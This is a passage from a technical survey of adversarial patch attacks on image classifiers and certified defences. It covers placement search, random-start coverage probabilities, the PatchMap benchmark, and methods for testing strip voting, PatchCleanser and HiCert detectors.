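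Interpolation can also take an attack outside the threat set that a certificate covers. A 32-pixel patch at a half-pixel position alters 33 columns, the outer two at half strength, so it is too wide for a certificate against 32-pixel patches. The tester should round the position to whole pixels and check that the attack still works.

Wei and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. Their agent assigns a probability to every permitted placement and draws five placements per round. For each one, the attack optimises new patch content for 150 steps on surrogate models, which are other face-recognition models that the attacker can inspect. It then sends the patched image to the target model, and the agent's reward is higher when the target's score for the correct person falls further. The agent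 also learns how much weight to give each surrogate and what step size to use.

Against FaceNet, this attack succeeded on 96.65% of images with an average of 11 queries to the target model. The query count excludes gradient calculations on the surrogates, which total about 5,000 for 11 queries with three surrogates and 150 steps per placement. The attack also depends on having surrogates similar to the target. Against ArcFace50, its success rate was 72.09% with three surrogates but only 16.89% with FaceNet as the sole surrogate.

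A tester with full access could run the same agent directly on the defended system, without surrogates. If the agent could try only 80 placements, the number Levine and Feizi drew at random, it would have to learn a good deal from the first few dozen to do better than random sampling.

### Joint and alternating optimisation

An alternating attack changes the content while the placement stays fixed, then the placement while the content stays fixed. It can get stuck even if it makes the best possible choice at every turn. Suppose there are two placements and two contents, with these losses:

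| | Placement 1 | Placement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Content A | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Content B | 0.4 | 3.0 |

An attack that has reached content A at placement 1 cannot improve by changing only the content or only the placement. It has to change both together to reach the best result, 3.0.

Rao's attack and *Sparse-RS* both alternate between changing the patch's content and moving it, but they switch every few steps, so they start moving the patch before its content is highly specialised. GDPA changes content and placement together, but its gradients still lead only to a nearby peak. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by creating content from scratch for every placement, which takes 150 steps each time.

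Wei and colleagues conclude that joint optimisation is better. Their table gives success rates for attacks meant to hide a person's identity. TPA, an earlier reinforcement-learning attack, first builds a dictionary of textures and then searches for a texture and a placement.

| Attack | FaceNet | ArcFace50 | CosFace50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement only, fixed content | 48.8% | 35.4% | 42.9% |
| Content only, fixed placement | 65.8% | 41.6% | 43.5% |
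| Alternating (Rao and colleagues, adapted) | 76.8% | 61.6% | 55.1% |
| Two stages (TPA) | 94.5% | 65.4% | 61.4% |
| Joint (Wei and colleagues) | 96.7% | 72.1% | 62.5% |

The table is good evidence for searching over both placement and content. It is weaker evidence for searching over them jointly, because the attacks also differ in how they obtain content. The adapted version of Rao's attack had to estimate gradients from queries to the target, while the joint attack had exact gradients from its surrogates. A fairer comparison would use the same content updates in both attacks and change only the order in which they update placement and content.

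### How much a search gains over random placement

Li and Ji compared GDPA's chosen placements with random ones on undefended models. Each cell gives the success rate with random placement, then with chosen placement.

| Images | 1% of pixels | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 35.1% → 39.6% | 59.4% → 64.1% | 86.3% → 91.3% | 93.5% → 94.3% |
| Faces | 35.4% → 46.3% | 58.8% → 76.4% | 82.7% → 88.4% | 96.5% → 99.5% |
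| ImageNet | 91.6% → 96.3% | 93.5% → 96.9% | 98.1% → 99.7% | 99.7% → 99.8% |

The gain from choosing the placement is largest for small patches on faces and almost disappears on ImageNet once the patch covers 10% of the image, where nearly any placement works. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of placement, because the generator receives only the image. In the random version, it presumably had to produce the patch's content without knowing where the patch would go.

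In a further test on faces, Li and Ji fixed a 32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of the image, at each of 25 positions in turn. The best position, near the eyes, gave a success rate of 73.9%, which is 15.1 points above random placement and only 2.5 below GDPA. Most of GDPA's gain over random placement therefore came from one good position shared by all the faces, and little came from adapting the position to each face. An attacker who tried all 25 positions on every face and kept any success would reach at least 73.9%, and quite possibly more than GDPA's 76.4%.

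Rao and colleagues provide a better test for defended models, because their attacks with random and searched placements update the patch content in the same way. The next table gives accuracy under attack for 8 by 8 patches and a small ResNet. Each attack had 30 starts of 100 steps and three starts of 1,000 steps, and an image counted as broken if any start succeeded.

| Images and training | Fixed placement | Random placement | Search, one direction | Search, four directions |
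|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ordinary training | 87.5% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Traffic signs, patches at a fixed placement | 97.0% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Traffic signs, patches placed by four-way search | 96.7% | 92.6% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10, patches at random placements | 49.0% | 39.1% | 38.5% | 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10, patches placed by four-way search | 72.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

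In most rows, switching from a fixed placement to random ones lowers accuracy far more than switching from random placements to a search. The search still lowers accuracy by a further 2.4 to 8.3 points. Trying four directions instead of one rarely lowers it much more, although it takes two and a half times as many forward passes.

The gain from moving the patch also depends on the budget. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with random placements, three starts of 100 steps without movement reduced accuracy to 81.9%. Three starts of 50 steps with one trial move per step reduced it to 73.7%, using the same number of forward passes and half as many gradients. The search's advantage was therefore 8.2 points at this small budget, but with the full budget in the table it was only 0.6 points for one direction and 2.4 for four on the same network.

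Running more steps at each placement strengthened the attack more than searching for a placement or trying more placements did. With 3,000 steps in total, 30 random starts of 100 steps each reduced that network's accuracy to 67.0%, while three starts of 1,000 steps each reduced it to 42.8%. A tester who sees no improvement from a placement search should therefore first check that the runs optimising the patch's content are long enough.

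### The defender's search

Defenders face a similar search problem when they train a model. PatchCleanser can certify an image only if the base model labels it correctly under every pair of masks, so training should focus on the pairs most likely to cause errors. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* replaces the randomly placed squares used in PatchCleanser's training with pairs of masks that give a high loss.

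With 36 masks, finding the worst pair for one image takes 666 predictions, and the defender would have to repeat this throughout training. The researchers instead use a greedy search that takes 71 predictions. It tries all 36 masks singly and keeps the one with the highest loss, then tries each of the other 35 together with it and keeps the pair with the highest loss. A second version takes only 26 predictions. It first tries nine large masks, then only the four smaller masks that together cover the worst large one, and repeats both stages to choose the second mask.

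The greedy search can miss the pair of masks with the highest loss. Suppose a dog is recognisable from either its head or its tail. Hiding the body alone gives a loss of 0.5, the head 0.3 and the tail 0.2, so the search keeps the body mask. Adding the head mask raises the loss to 0.9. The search never tries hiding the head and tail together, which would have given a loss of 2.5.

Such misses cannot invalidate a certificate, because certification still checks every pair, and they seem to reduce accuracy only slightly in practice. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet trained with the 71-prediction search had a certified accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 85.1% after an exhaustive search. On ImageNet, with patches covering 3% of the image and 36 masks, the 26-prediction version raised a vision transformer's certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% but lowered its clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%.

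The same experiments tested masking the region that Grad-CAM, a saliency method, marked as most important. With nine masks on ImageNet, a ResNet reached 46.9% certified accuracy using saliency, compared with 45.1% for random masks and 51.2% for the greedy search. On photographs of house numbers, saliency raised certified accuracy by only 0.1 points over random masks, while the greedy search, which measures the loss directly instead of predicting which regions matter, raised it by 11.7.

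Adversarial training also uses a placement search but gives no certificate. Rao and colleagues fill half of each training batch with patched images and rerun the attack as the model changes. On CIFAR-10, training with the four-way search gave 54.9% accuracy under their strongest search, compared with 36.7% for random placement, and clean accuracy did not fall. However, the search used more computation. When every method had 50 forward passes per training image, random placement did best on CIFAR-10, with 64.3% against 43.5% for the four-way search, because it could use all 50 to optimise the patch's content. On traffic signs, the one-direction search did best, with 89.6% against 80.0% for random placement.

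A model trained against one placement search may remain vulnerable to another. Wei and colleagues retrained FaceNet on GDPA's patches, which reduced GDPA's success rate from 100% to 51.49%. When they did the same with their own attack, its success rate fell only from 96.65% to 93.96%. They attribute the difference to placement. GDPA nearly always puts its patches on the eyes, nose or mouth, so the model trains on a narrow range of placements, whereas their own patches may appear anywhere else on the face.

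Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, consider it impractical to search for a new placement at every training step for object detectors, which have to find and label several objects in one image. They instead optimise patches over varying positions and aim for variety. Their method produced 25 patches in 113 hours, while the usual method took 49 hours to produce one. The new patches hid objects from the detector 60.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.9% for the single patch.

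## How many placements are enough

Suppose an attack fails at 80 random placements on an image. The image may be robust, or the attack may succeed at so few placements that all 80 draws missed them. Basic probability shows how rare those placements would have to be.

### The chance of missing every vulnerable placement

For a given attack and image, the vulnerable fraction q is the share of placements at which the attack succeeds. If it succeeds at 39 of 784 placements, q is about 5%. One placement chosen uniformly at random misses with probability 1 − q. If the attacker chooses N placements independently, these probabilities multiply, so all N miss with probability

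(1 − q)ᴺ.

The figures below come from this formula, not from an experiment.

| Vulnerable fraction q | All 5 draws miss | All 80 draws miss | Draws needed to miss at most 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 92% | 2,995 |
| 0.5% | 98% | 67% | 598 |
| 1% | 95% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 77% | 1.7% | 59 |
| 20% | 33% | almost 0% | 14 |

Five random placements are enough only for an attack that works in most positions. Xiang and colleagues used five per image in the PatchGuard experiments, and an undefended ResNet-50 was wrong on 99.9% of ImageNet images. If the attack succeeded at the same fraction q of placements on every image, (1 − q)⁵ = 0.001 would give q ≈ 75%. If q varied between images, its average would have to be higher, so the attack must have worked at roughly three quarters of all placements or more.

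The formula also gives an upper bound on q after a failed search. After 80 failures on one image, the tester can say with 95% confidence that q is below 3.7%, and after five failures only that it is below 45%. On an image with 784 placements, even the 3.7% bound allows about 29 vulnerable ones, so 80 failures do not establish that the image is robust, which would require it to have none.

An attack that starts from random content may fail even at a vulnerable placement, so q has to be the average, over all placements, of the chance that one run succeeds. In the earlier two-pixel example, one run found the successful content 32% of the time. If 5% of placements were vulnerable, q would be 1.6%, and all 80 starts would fail 28% of the time, instead of the 1.7% expected if every run at a vulnerable placement succeeded.

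The formula does not apply to placements the tester fixes in advance. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) tests a defence with one to four patches, always in the corners of the image, partly because flaws in medical images often appear near the edges. This is a reasonable test of corner patches, but an image that is vulnerable only near its centre will pass however often the tester repeats it.

### Neighbouring placements

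Vulnerable placements probably occur in clusters. Two 32-pixel patches offset by one pixel share 97% of their pixels, and when Chiang and colleagues merged neighbouring placements to speed up training, they assumed that adjacent patches lead to similar bounds. Clustering doesn't affect the formula, which requires independent draws but not independent outcomes at neighbouring placements. Whether the vulnerable 1% of placements form one block or are scattered across the image, 80 independent draws miss all of them 45% of the time.

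How well a grid works depends on whether the vulnerable placements are clustered. A 32-pixel patch has 37,249 possible placements in a 224-pixel image. If the vulnerable ones form a 19 by 19 block, about 1% of the total, a grid with one placement every 19 pixels is certain to hit the block with only 100 placements, while 100 random draws miss it 38% of the time. If the vulnerable placements are scattered, the grid may miss all of them, and running the same grid again would not help.

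Placements are also dependent when an attack moves its patch a few pixels at a time. One run may test hundreds of placements, but they are all close together, so a tester can't use their number as N. It is safer to set N to the number of independent starting placements and q to the chance that a run from a random start succeeds.

### Carrying 80 starts over to larger images

Levine and Feizi ran 80 starts on CIFAR-10 and drew a new placement for each. If the later tests of detection defences also drew a new placement for each start, 80 starts would cover the following shares of all placements on their larger images, assuming the images are 224 pixels wide and no placement is drawn twice.

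| Image width | Patch width | Placements | Share covered by 80 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 784 | 10% |
| 224 | 32 | 37,249 | 0.2% |
| 224 | 64 | 25,921 | 0.3% |
| 224 | 96 | 16,641 | 0.5% |

Covering 10% of the placements of a 32-pixel patch would take about 3,800 starts, and 80 starts cover only 0.2%. But the chance of a miss depends on q, the fraction of placements that are vulnerable, not on the total number of placements. If the vulnerable region grows in proportion to the image, q stays the same and 80 starts work as well as they did when they covered 10% of placements.

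Random starts work much less well if success depends on exact alignment, as it did for Karmon and colleagues' square patches. If 40 placements are vulnerable in both images, the vulnerable fraction q is about 5% on CIFAR-10, and 80 starts miss all of them 1.5% of the time. In the larger image, q is about 0.1% and 80 starts miss them all 92% of the time. A number of starts that was adequate on small images may be adequate or far too small on large ones, so a tester has to measure q.

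### PatchMap

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured something close to q by trying ready-made patches at thousands of placements per image, producing a data set called PatchMap. The patches come from Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), who made ten for *ImageNet-Patch*, each 50 pixels wide and aimed at one label, such as "plate" or "electric guitar". They optimised each patch on 20 photographs to fool three networks at once, while shifting it by up to 68 pixels from the centre and rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees. Pasting the finished patches onto test images gives a quick, rough measure of a model's robustness.

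Pintor and colleagues call the resulting figure robust accuracy, but they average it over random shifts and rotations. An attacker who chooses the placement for each image can do much more damage, as PatchMap shows. Kimhi and colleagues moved patches 50, 25 and 10 pixels wide across each image in two-pixel steps, without rotating them, and recorded the label and confidence of an ordinary ResNet-50 at each position.

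The August preprint of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes testing ten patches on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With three sizes and 12,544 positions, that would take almost 19 billion predictions, but the preprint reports running 110 million, enough for only about 290 images. The later journal version explains most of the difference. It says the released data cover 2,000 images and two patches, or 150.5 million predictions, although other passages in the same article still give the old numbers.

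For each patch, the table shows the share of images that the ResNet-50 mislabels, among those it labels correctly without a patch. The segmentation method uses a second network to outline objects and puts the patch where that network detects an object with the highest confidence.

| Patch | Width | One random placement | Segmentation | Best placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 | 39% | 46% | 84% |
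| Plate | 25 | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| Electric guitar | 50 | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| Electric guitar | 25 | 19% | 22% | 82% |

On any one image, a single random placement succeeds with probability q, so the random column estimates the average of q over all images. The best placement succeeds whenever q is above zero, so the best-placement column gives the share of images with at least one vulnerable placement. The two columns can rank patches differently. With 50-pixel patches, the plate works at more placements on average, but the guitar works somewhere on more images. A tester who used one random placement per image would conclude that the guitar is the weaker patch, although it is more dangerous when the attacker can choose the placement.

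Using segmentation to place the patch recovers little of the difference between random placement and the most damaging placement. For the 50-pixel plate patch, segmentation gains 3 to 7 points over random placement on the six models in the journal version, less than the 8 to 13 points over "random or fixed placements" reported in the abstract. On the ResNet-50, the most damaging placement gains 45 points over random placement. Kimhi and colleagues found that most of the most damaging placements lie on the object, but that much of the object is not especially vulnerable. For example, covering a dog's head does more harm than covering its back.

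### Why the average is not enough

The average of q, the fraction of placements at which an image is vulnerable, and the share of images with q above zero do not determine how many random placements an attack needs. For the 25-pixel plate patch, the average is 19% and the share is 79%. Two invented sets of images match these figures. In set A, 79% of the images have a q of 24%. In set B, 18.4% are vulnerable at every placement and 60.6% at only 1% of placements. The remaining 21% in each set have no vulnerable placement.

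| | 1 draw | 5 draws | 80 draws | Every placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, images mislabelled | 19% | 59% | 79% | 79% |
| Set B, images mislabelled | 19% | 21% | 52% | 79% |

Eighty draws find practically every vulnerable image in set A but miss about a third of them in set B. To tell the two apart, a tester needs the whole distribution of q. Kimhi and colleagues plot it as a curve, S(q), the share of images that a patch fools at more than a fraction q of all positions. The expected share that N random placements would fool is then

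∫₀¹ N(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹ S(q) dq.

For N = 1, this is the area under the curve, which equals the average of q. Anyone with the PatchMap data can therefore calculate the result of 5, 80 or 1,000 random placements without rerunning the model.

### The limits of PatchMap

PatchMap keeps the patch content fixed, while the attacks described earlier optimise it again at each placement. Its figures therefore underestimate how vulnerable the network is. In the PatchGuard experiments, optimised patches covering 3% of the image worked at about three quarters of placements on the same type of network, while the plate patch covered 5% and worked at 39%. The plate patch also did better on ResNet-18, one of the three networks that Pintor and colleagues had optimised it to fool, with 57% at random placements. About 39% of the possible placements of a 50-pixel patch lie outside the range of shifts that Pintor and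 colleagues used.

A patch can also cause an error by hiding part of the object. PatchMap counts any wrong label as a success, so its figures do not separate this effect from the effect of the pattern. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, three adversarially trained networks lost between 13 and 15.5 points of accuracy, but predicted the patch's target label on at most 0.5% of images. Hiding the object may explain much of that loss. Random patterns did less damage than the patches, but Pintor and colleagues did not compare the two at the best placement for each image.

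PatchMap needs a similar control, such as the grey rectangle that Wu and colleagues use in their placement search. If a 50-pixel grey square also fooled 70% of the images at its best placement, hiding the object would explain most of the 84%, and the optimised pattern would add little. Those images would still count as vulnerable, since the attacker is allowed to use a grey patch.

Some of the numbers need checking. Kimhi and colleagues write that a 10-pixel patch covers barely 2% of the image, but a 10 × 10 patch covers 100 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%. At its best placement, a patch of this size fooled 69% (plate) or 71% (guitar) of the images. That seems high for a patch with fixed content, given that *Sparse-RS* used optimised patches of four times the area and succeeded on 79.5% of images against a ResNet.

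The confidence figures are also inconsistent. For the 50-pixel plate patch, the ResNet-50's confidence in the correct label falls by 0.62 on average at the worst position. The journal version gives a fall of 0.63 for random placement and 0.69 for segmentation. No placement can cause a larger fall than the worst position, so the three figures cannot all use the same images and the same measure.

The journal version also describes a preliminary test on 50 images that tried all ten patches at every pixel position. The best-placement figures for the plate and the guitar were 84% and 94%, the same as in the main results for 2,000 images. This may be a coincidence, or one set may have been copied from the other. If the figures come from only 50 images, the 84% could be off by about ten points in either direction. These problems make the exact percentages less certain than they look, but they don't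 threaten the main finding, because the gap between random and best placement is several times larger than that error.

### Checking whether a search has tried enough placements

A simple check is to plot attacked accuracy against the number of random starts and see whether it is still falling. One set of runs is enough for the whole curve if the attack completes all N starts on each image instead of stopping at the first success. If s of the N starts succeeded on an image, then n starts picked at random from the N would all have failed with probability

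C(N − s, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n starts from N. The average over all images gives attacked accuracy after n starts, for every n up to N.

The number of images on which exactly one start succeeded can be used to estimate how many more images further starts would break. If each start independently succeeds on an image with probability q, the chance of exactly one success in N starts is Nq(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹. The chance that the first success comes at the last start is q(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹, which is N times smaller. If 20 of 500 images had exactly one success in 80 starts, the 80th start therefore broke about 20/80 = 0.25 new images on average. Each later start is expected to break no more than that, so another 80 would break at most about 20 more images, or 4% of the test set.

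A flat curve can still be misleading. Suppose that 15% of the images have a vulnerable fraction of 0.1%. Going from 40 to 80 starts would break about another 0.6% of the test set, or three images in 500. A tester might well conclude that the search had finished, even though almost 14% of the test set would still be vulnerable and unbroken.

Only a search of every placement, at least on some of the images, can reveal such cases. Researchers have used this kind of check for attacks that shift and rotate the whole image. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tried a grid of 775 combinations of shift and angle on each image, which reduced a network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 31%. They found that the grid was a much stronger attack than gradient steps on the shift and angle. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations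 suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested whether such a grid was fine enough by repeating some of the experiments with 7,500 transformations, and accuracy fell only slightly further.

For patches on CIFAR-10, an exhaustive search is practical if the tester attacks only the images that the system labels correctly but cannot certify. With strip voting, these are about 26% of the test set, or 131 of 500 images. Attacking them once at each of the 784 placements takes about 103,000 runs, compared with 40,000 for 80 starts on all 500 images. If the attack recomputes only the eight strips that the patch touches, the exhaustive search takes less computation than the original attack, which recomputed all 32.

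The same approach is too slow for 32-pixel patches on ImageNet. PatchCleanser leaves about 109 of 500 images correct but uncertified, and trying all 37,249 placements on each would take 4.1 million runs. A grid with a stride of 8 has 625 placements and takes a manageable 68,000 or so runs. The tester can also search every placement on a handful of images to see what the grid misses.

### What a coarse grid can miss

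A tester who uses a grid should report its stride, because even a stride of 2 skips about three quarters of the placements. According to the journal version of the PatchMap study, a stride of 2 gave the same results as a stride of 1 in the test on 50 images, because the first layer of a ResNet-50 also moves in steps of two pixels. This explanation is doubtful, because moving a patch by two pixels shifts that layer's output by one position, but moving it by one pixel changes how the patch lines up with the layer's windows. The skipped placements more likely made no difference because Pintor and colleagues had optimised the patches to withstand shifts. Patch content fitted to a single placement may behave differently.

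If an attack optimises the content at each placement, the tester can estimate the effect of the stride by also running the attack on the grid with a slightly larger patch. As with PatchCleanser's masks, patches of n + d − 1 pixels on a grid with stride d cover every placement of an n-pixel patch. With a stride of 8, 39-pixel patches at 625 placements cover all 37,249 placements of a 32-pixel patch, so the larger patch on the grid can reproduce any attack that uses the smaller one, wherever it is placed. If attacked accuracy is 66% with the 32-pixel patch on the grid and 64% with the 39-pixel patch, testing the skipped placements would lower accuracy by at most about two points, as long as the attack optimises both sizes equally well. This works better for voting defences than for masking ones, because a 39-pixel patch can extend beyond masks designed for 32 pixels and may succeed for that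 reason alone.

### Comparing several searches

Different search methods may break different images. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) counts an image as vulnerable if any of the methods tested breaks it, then scores each method by the share of vulnerable images it finds. The study compares a grid, random sampling and PGD on attacks that may change an image in only one to six directions. On an undefended classifier, the grid and PGD with 10 or 20 restarts each found nearly all the vulnerable images. On a defended one, PGD missed images that the grid or random sampling found. A search that finds nearly all the vulnerable images on an undefended model may therefore miss some on a defended one.

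A tester could compare three ways of placing the patch: choosing positions at random, running a search that starts with a grey square, and moving the patch during the attack. If the three methods together break 50 images and random placement alone breaks 40, random placement scores 80%. This score is too high if all three methods miss some of the same vulnerable images, so the comparison should include some images on which the tester has tried every placement.

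### Using the certificate to narrow the search

On an uncertified image, the proof often fails at only some placements, and an attack can ignore the others. Suppose a recount of the votes in strip voting shows that the correct class could lose at only four of the 28 horizontal positions. No patch can succeed at the other 24, so the attack needs to search only 4 × 28 = 112 of the 784 placements.

PatchCleanser's proof also lets a tester rule out some placements. If the base model labels the image correctly under mask A alone and under A combined with each other mask, no patch that A covers can change the answer, even if other pairs of masks cause errors. Each of the 36 masks covers 33 × 33 = 1,089 placements, so if only one pair causes an error, at most 2,178 placements, or about 6% of the total, are open to attack. But if a single mask hides the whole object, the model will probably be wrong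 under every pair that includes it. Every mask then belongs to a failing pair, and the tester can't rule out any placements.

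## Attacking the defended system and not only its base model

Testers can save computation by searching only the placements that a proof leaves open, but the attack still needs a useful gradient at those placements. Many certified defences end in a step that provides none, such as counting votes, comparing a confidence with a threshold or checking whether several labels agree. Testers have to find a way around that step, and the method they choose determines how informative their result is.

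### Why votes, thresholds and masks stop a gradient

In strip voting, a strip votes for a class if it gives that class a probability of at least 0.3. Suppose an attack step lowers a strip's probability for the correct class from 0.80 to 0.78. The strip still votes for that class, so the vote count does not change. The gradient of the vote count with respect to this probability is therefore zero, as it is at every probability except 0.3, where the vote jumps and no gradient exists.

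An attack that uses the gradient of the vote count gets a zero gradient at every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so the patch keeps its random starting content for all 150 steps and the attack records the image as unbroken. A long attack on a robust image would produce the same result. To tell the two apart, a tester can check whether the patch content has changed.

PatchCleanser has the same problem. It labels each masked copy of the image and checks whether the labels agree. A patch can bring nine masked copies close to a wrong label without changing any of their labels, and the result of the check will not reflect that progress.

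A gradient can also be zero because a mask covers the whole patch. That zero is correct, since the prediction under that mask does not depend on the patch content. Testers should work around the thresholds but keep the masks unchanged, because changing them would mean testing a different system.

### Transferring a patch or building a stand-in

The simplest approach is a transfer attack. The tester attacks the base model, which has ordinary gradients, and then runs the patched images through the complete defence. Each attack step takes one prediction, rather than the dozens needed to attack the complete defence, and the tester can reuse the same patched images to compare several defences.

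The base model may be easy to fool with a patch almost anywhere, while the defended system is open to attack at only a few placements. An attack that keeps the patch with the most effect on the base model can therefore miss those placements. For example, if PatchCleanser's check fails for just one pair of masks, only about 6% of the placements are open.

The other approach is to replace the hard step with a smooth one. For example, Levine and Feizi attacked strip voting by using the average of the strips' probabilities in place of their votes. They adapted the idea from an attack on classifiers that vote over randomly noised copies of an image. That attack has to estimate the gradient from a sample of copies, whereas the gradient of an average over only 32 strips can be computed exactly.

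The average is a rough substitute for a vote count, as the earlier example with two patch contents showed, and it ignores which class gains the lost votes. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 21 votes to 11, and the patch touches eight strips that all vote for the correct class. The correct class still wins by 13 to 11 if the attack spreads those eight votes over classes other than the runner-up, but it loses by 19 to 13 if all eight go to the runner-up.

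A closer stand-in would target one rival class t and replace each vote with a smooth curve. For every strip the patch touches, the attack would try to increase

σ((p_t − 0.3)/T) − σ((p_y − 0.3)/T)

where p_t and p_y are the strip's probabilities for the rival and the correct class, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A small T makes the curve close to a real vote but almost flat away from 0.3, so the attack could start with T = 0.2 and lower it gradually. Levine and Feizi used only the plain average, so it is unclear how much this would gain.

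An attack on a masking defence can use a stand-in that averages the loss over all masked copies in which the patch is visible. The patch then has to work whichever of those masks the defence applies.

### Which results are valid upper bounds

A patched image counts against a defence if it lies inside the threat set and the real defended system gets it wrong, however the attacker found it. Attacking the base model and attacking a stand-in for the defended system both give a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, as long as the tester checks every success on the real system. The stand-in usually gives the tighter bound because it takes the defence into account. A tester can also run both attacks and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

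The accuracy of the stand-in itself is not a bound. In the following invented example, a patch touches eight of the 32 strips.

| Strips | Probability, correct class | Probability, rival | Votes, correct class | Votes, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 untouched | 0.55 | 0.25 | 13 | 0 |
| 11 untouched | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 11 |
| 8 touched | 0.35 | 0.65 | 8 | 8 |
| Average or total | 0.33 | 0.59 | 21 | 19 |

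The stand-in predicts the rival class because that class has a much higher average probability. The real system still gives the correct answer by 21 votes to 19, since the touched strips vote for both classes. Counting this image as broken would understate the system's robustness.

Measuring the base model's accuracy under attack is also no substitute for testing the defended system. In one of the MRCert experiments described below, the base model labelled 14.6% of the attacked images correctly, while PatchCURE, running on the same base model, labelled 67.6% of them correctly.

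### The test of strip voting

Levine and Feizi attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images with 5 by 5 patches and compared the defended system with an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with the same settings. The defended system was much more robust, and its accuracy under attack stayed above the certified bound.

That second finding is a weaker test than it sounds. Certified accuracy was about 58% and clean accuracy about 84%, so any accuracy under attack between those two figures would have been consistent with the bound, including the 84% or so from an attack that changed no pixels.

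Comparing totals can also hide a fault. Suppose 288 of the 500 images have a certificate and the system still labels 350 correctly under attack. The bound holds because 350 is more than 288, but the other 150 could include five certified images, which would mean that the proof or the code is wrong. A tester should therefore check each certified image separately. The attack tries about 3.5 million patched versions of the 288 certified images, and one wrong label among them is enough to reveal an error.

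How strongly a failure to break any certified image suggests that the certification code is sound depends on whether the attack would have detected a fault. The tester can check this by introducing one deliberately. If the patch width in the code is set to three pixels, the code will certify any image with a lead above 12 votes, although a 5-pixel patch requires a lead above 16. Some images with leads of 13 to 16 votes will then have false certificates. If the attack breaks none of these images with 5-pixel patches, its failure to break the correctly certified images is weak evidence that the code is sound.

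### Attacking a detector

A plain masking detector compares the label of the whole image with the labels of its masked copies and warns if any of them differ. It certifies an image if every masked copy gets the correct label. Many images fail this test. For example, a model may label a 50 km/h speed-limit sign correctly but label it "100" when a mask hides part of it. An attacker can then place a patch in the area that mask covers and try to get the model to label the whole image and all the other masked copies "100" as well. If this works, all the labels agree and the detector gives no warning.

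Zhou and colleagues designed HiCert to cover many such images by also using confidence. HiCert warns if any masked copy has a different label from the whole image, or the same label with a confidence below a threshold τ. It certifies an image if every masked copy with a wrong label has a confidence below τ.

This is enough because one of the masks covers the patch, and under that mask the model makes the same prediction for the patched image as for the clean one. If the model mislabels the unmasked patched image, the prediction under that mask either differs from the wrong label or matches it with confidence below τ. HiCert warns in both cases.

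The drawback is more false alarms. These figures are for ImageNet with 32-pixel patches. The certified share includes images that the model mislabels even without a patch.

| Detector | Images certified | Correct clean images with a warning | Mislabelled clean images without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masking detector | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 81.6% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 90.1% | 37.6% | 10.3% |
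| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 93.8% | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 97.5% | 83.4% | 1.3% |

At τ = 1, HiCert would certify every image but also warn about every image, so it would be completely safe but of no practical use. A detector's success rate therefore has to be read alongside its false-alarm rate.

Zhou and colleagues ran the attack mentioned earlier on images from ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs. The attack reused the 80-start settings with patches 32 to 96 pixels wide, and took gradients only from the base model. A detector failed on an image if the attack produced even one wrong label without a warning. The defence success ratio is the share of images on which the detector did not fail.

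In Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet example, the ratio was 94% for HiCert at τ = 0.8 and 67.2% for the plain detector. PatchGuard++, an earlier detector that ignores differing labels when their confidence is low, reached at most 49.4% at the same threshold. HiCert stayed above 80% for every dataset and patch size. The plain detector failed on 18.6% to 27.7% of CIFAR-100 images and 6.8% to 18.8% of traffic signs, depending on the patch size.

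The plain detector's 67.2% is lower than the 69.3% of ImageNet images it certifies, but this does not show that the proof is wrong. The 69.3% was measured on all 50,000 validation images and the 67.2% on 500 of them, where sampling error alone is about two points. The 67.2% may also be for a larger patch, since the paper does not give the patch size for that example. Zhou and colleagues report that every success ratio was above the matching certified share.

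On ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, the attack found a silent failure for almost every image that the plain detector could not certify. The bounds from the proof and the attack are therefore nearly equal in this setting, so the proof is tight and the attack is strong enough, even though it used no information about the detector. The attack probably succeeds because the wrong label predicted under a mask is often the model's second-ranked label for the whole image, and an untargeted attack tends to push towards that label anyway.

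If the 6.8% failure rate on traffic signs belongs to the smallest patch, as seems likely, the defence's success ratio was 93.2%, and about 74% of images were certified. That would mean the attack succeeded on a little more than a quarter of the uncertified images. The 19-point gap between the success ratio and the certified share could come from a loose proof or from an attack that ignored the defence.

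An attack designed for the detector could help settle this. The proof shows that a patch can't cause a silent failure if it is covered by a mask under which the model predicts the correct label. If the prediction is wrong under only one of the 36 masks, a silent failure is possible at no more than 1,089 of the 37,249 placements, and 80 random starts miss all of them about 9% of the time. The tester could instead place every patch where that mask covers it and target the label predicted under the mask. Against HiCert, the only masks worth trying are those under which the model predicts a wrong label with a confidence of at least τ.

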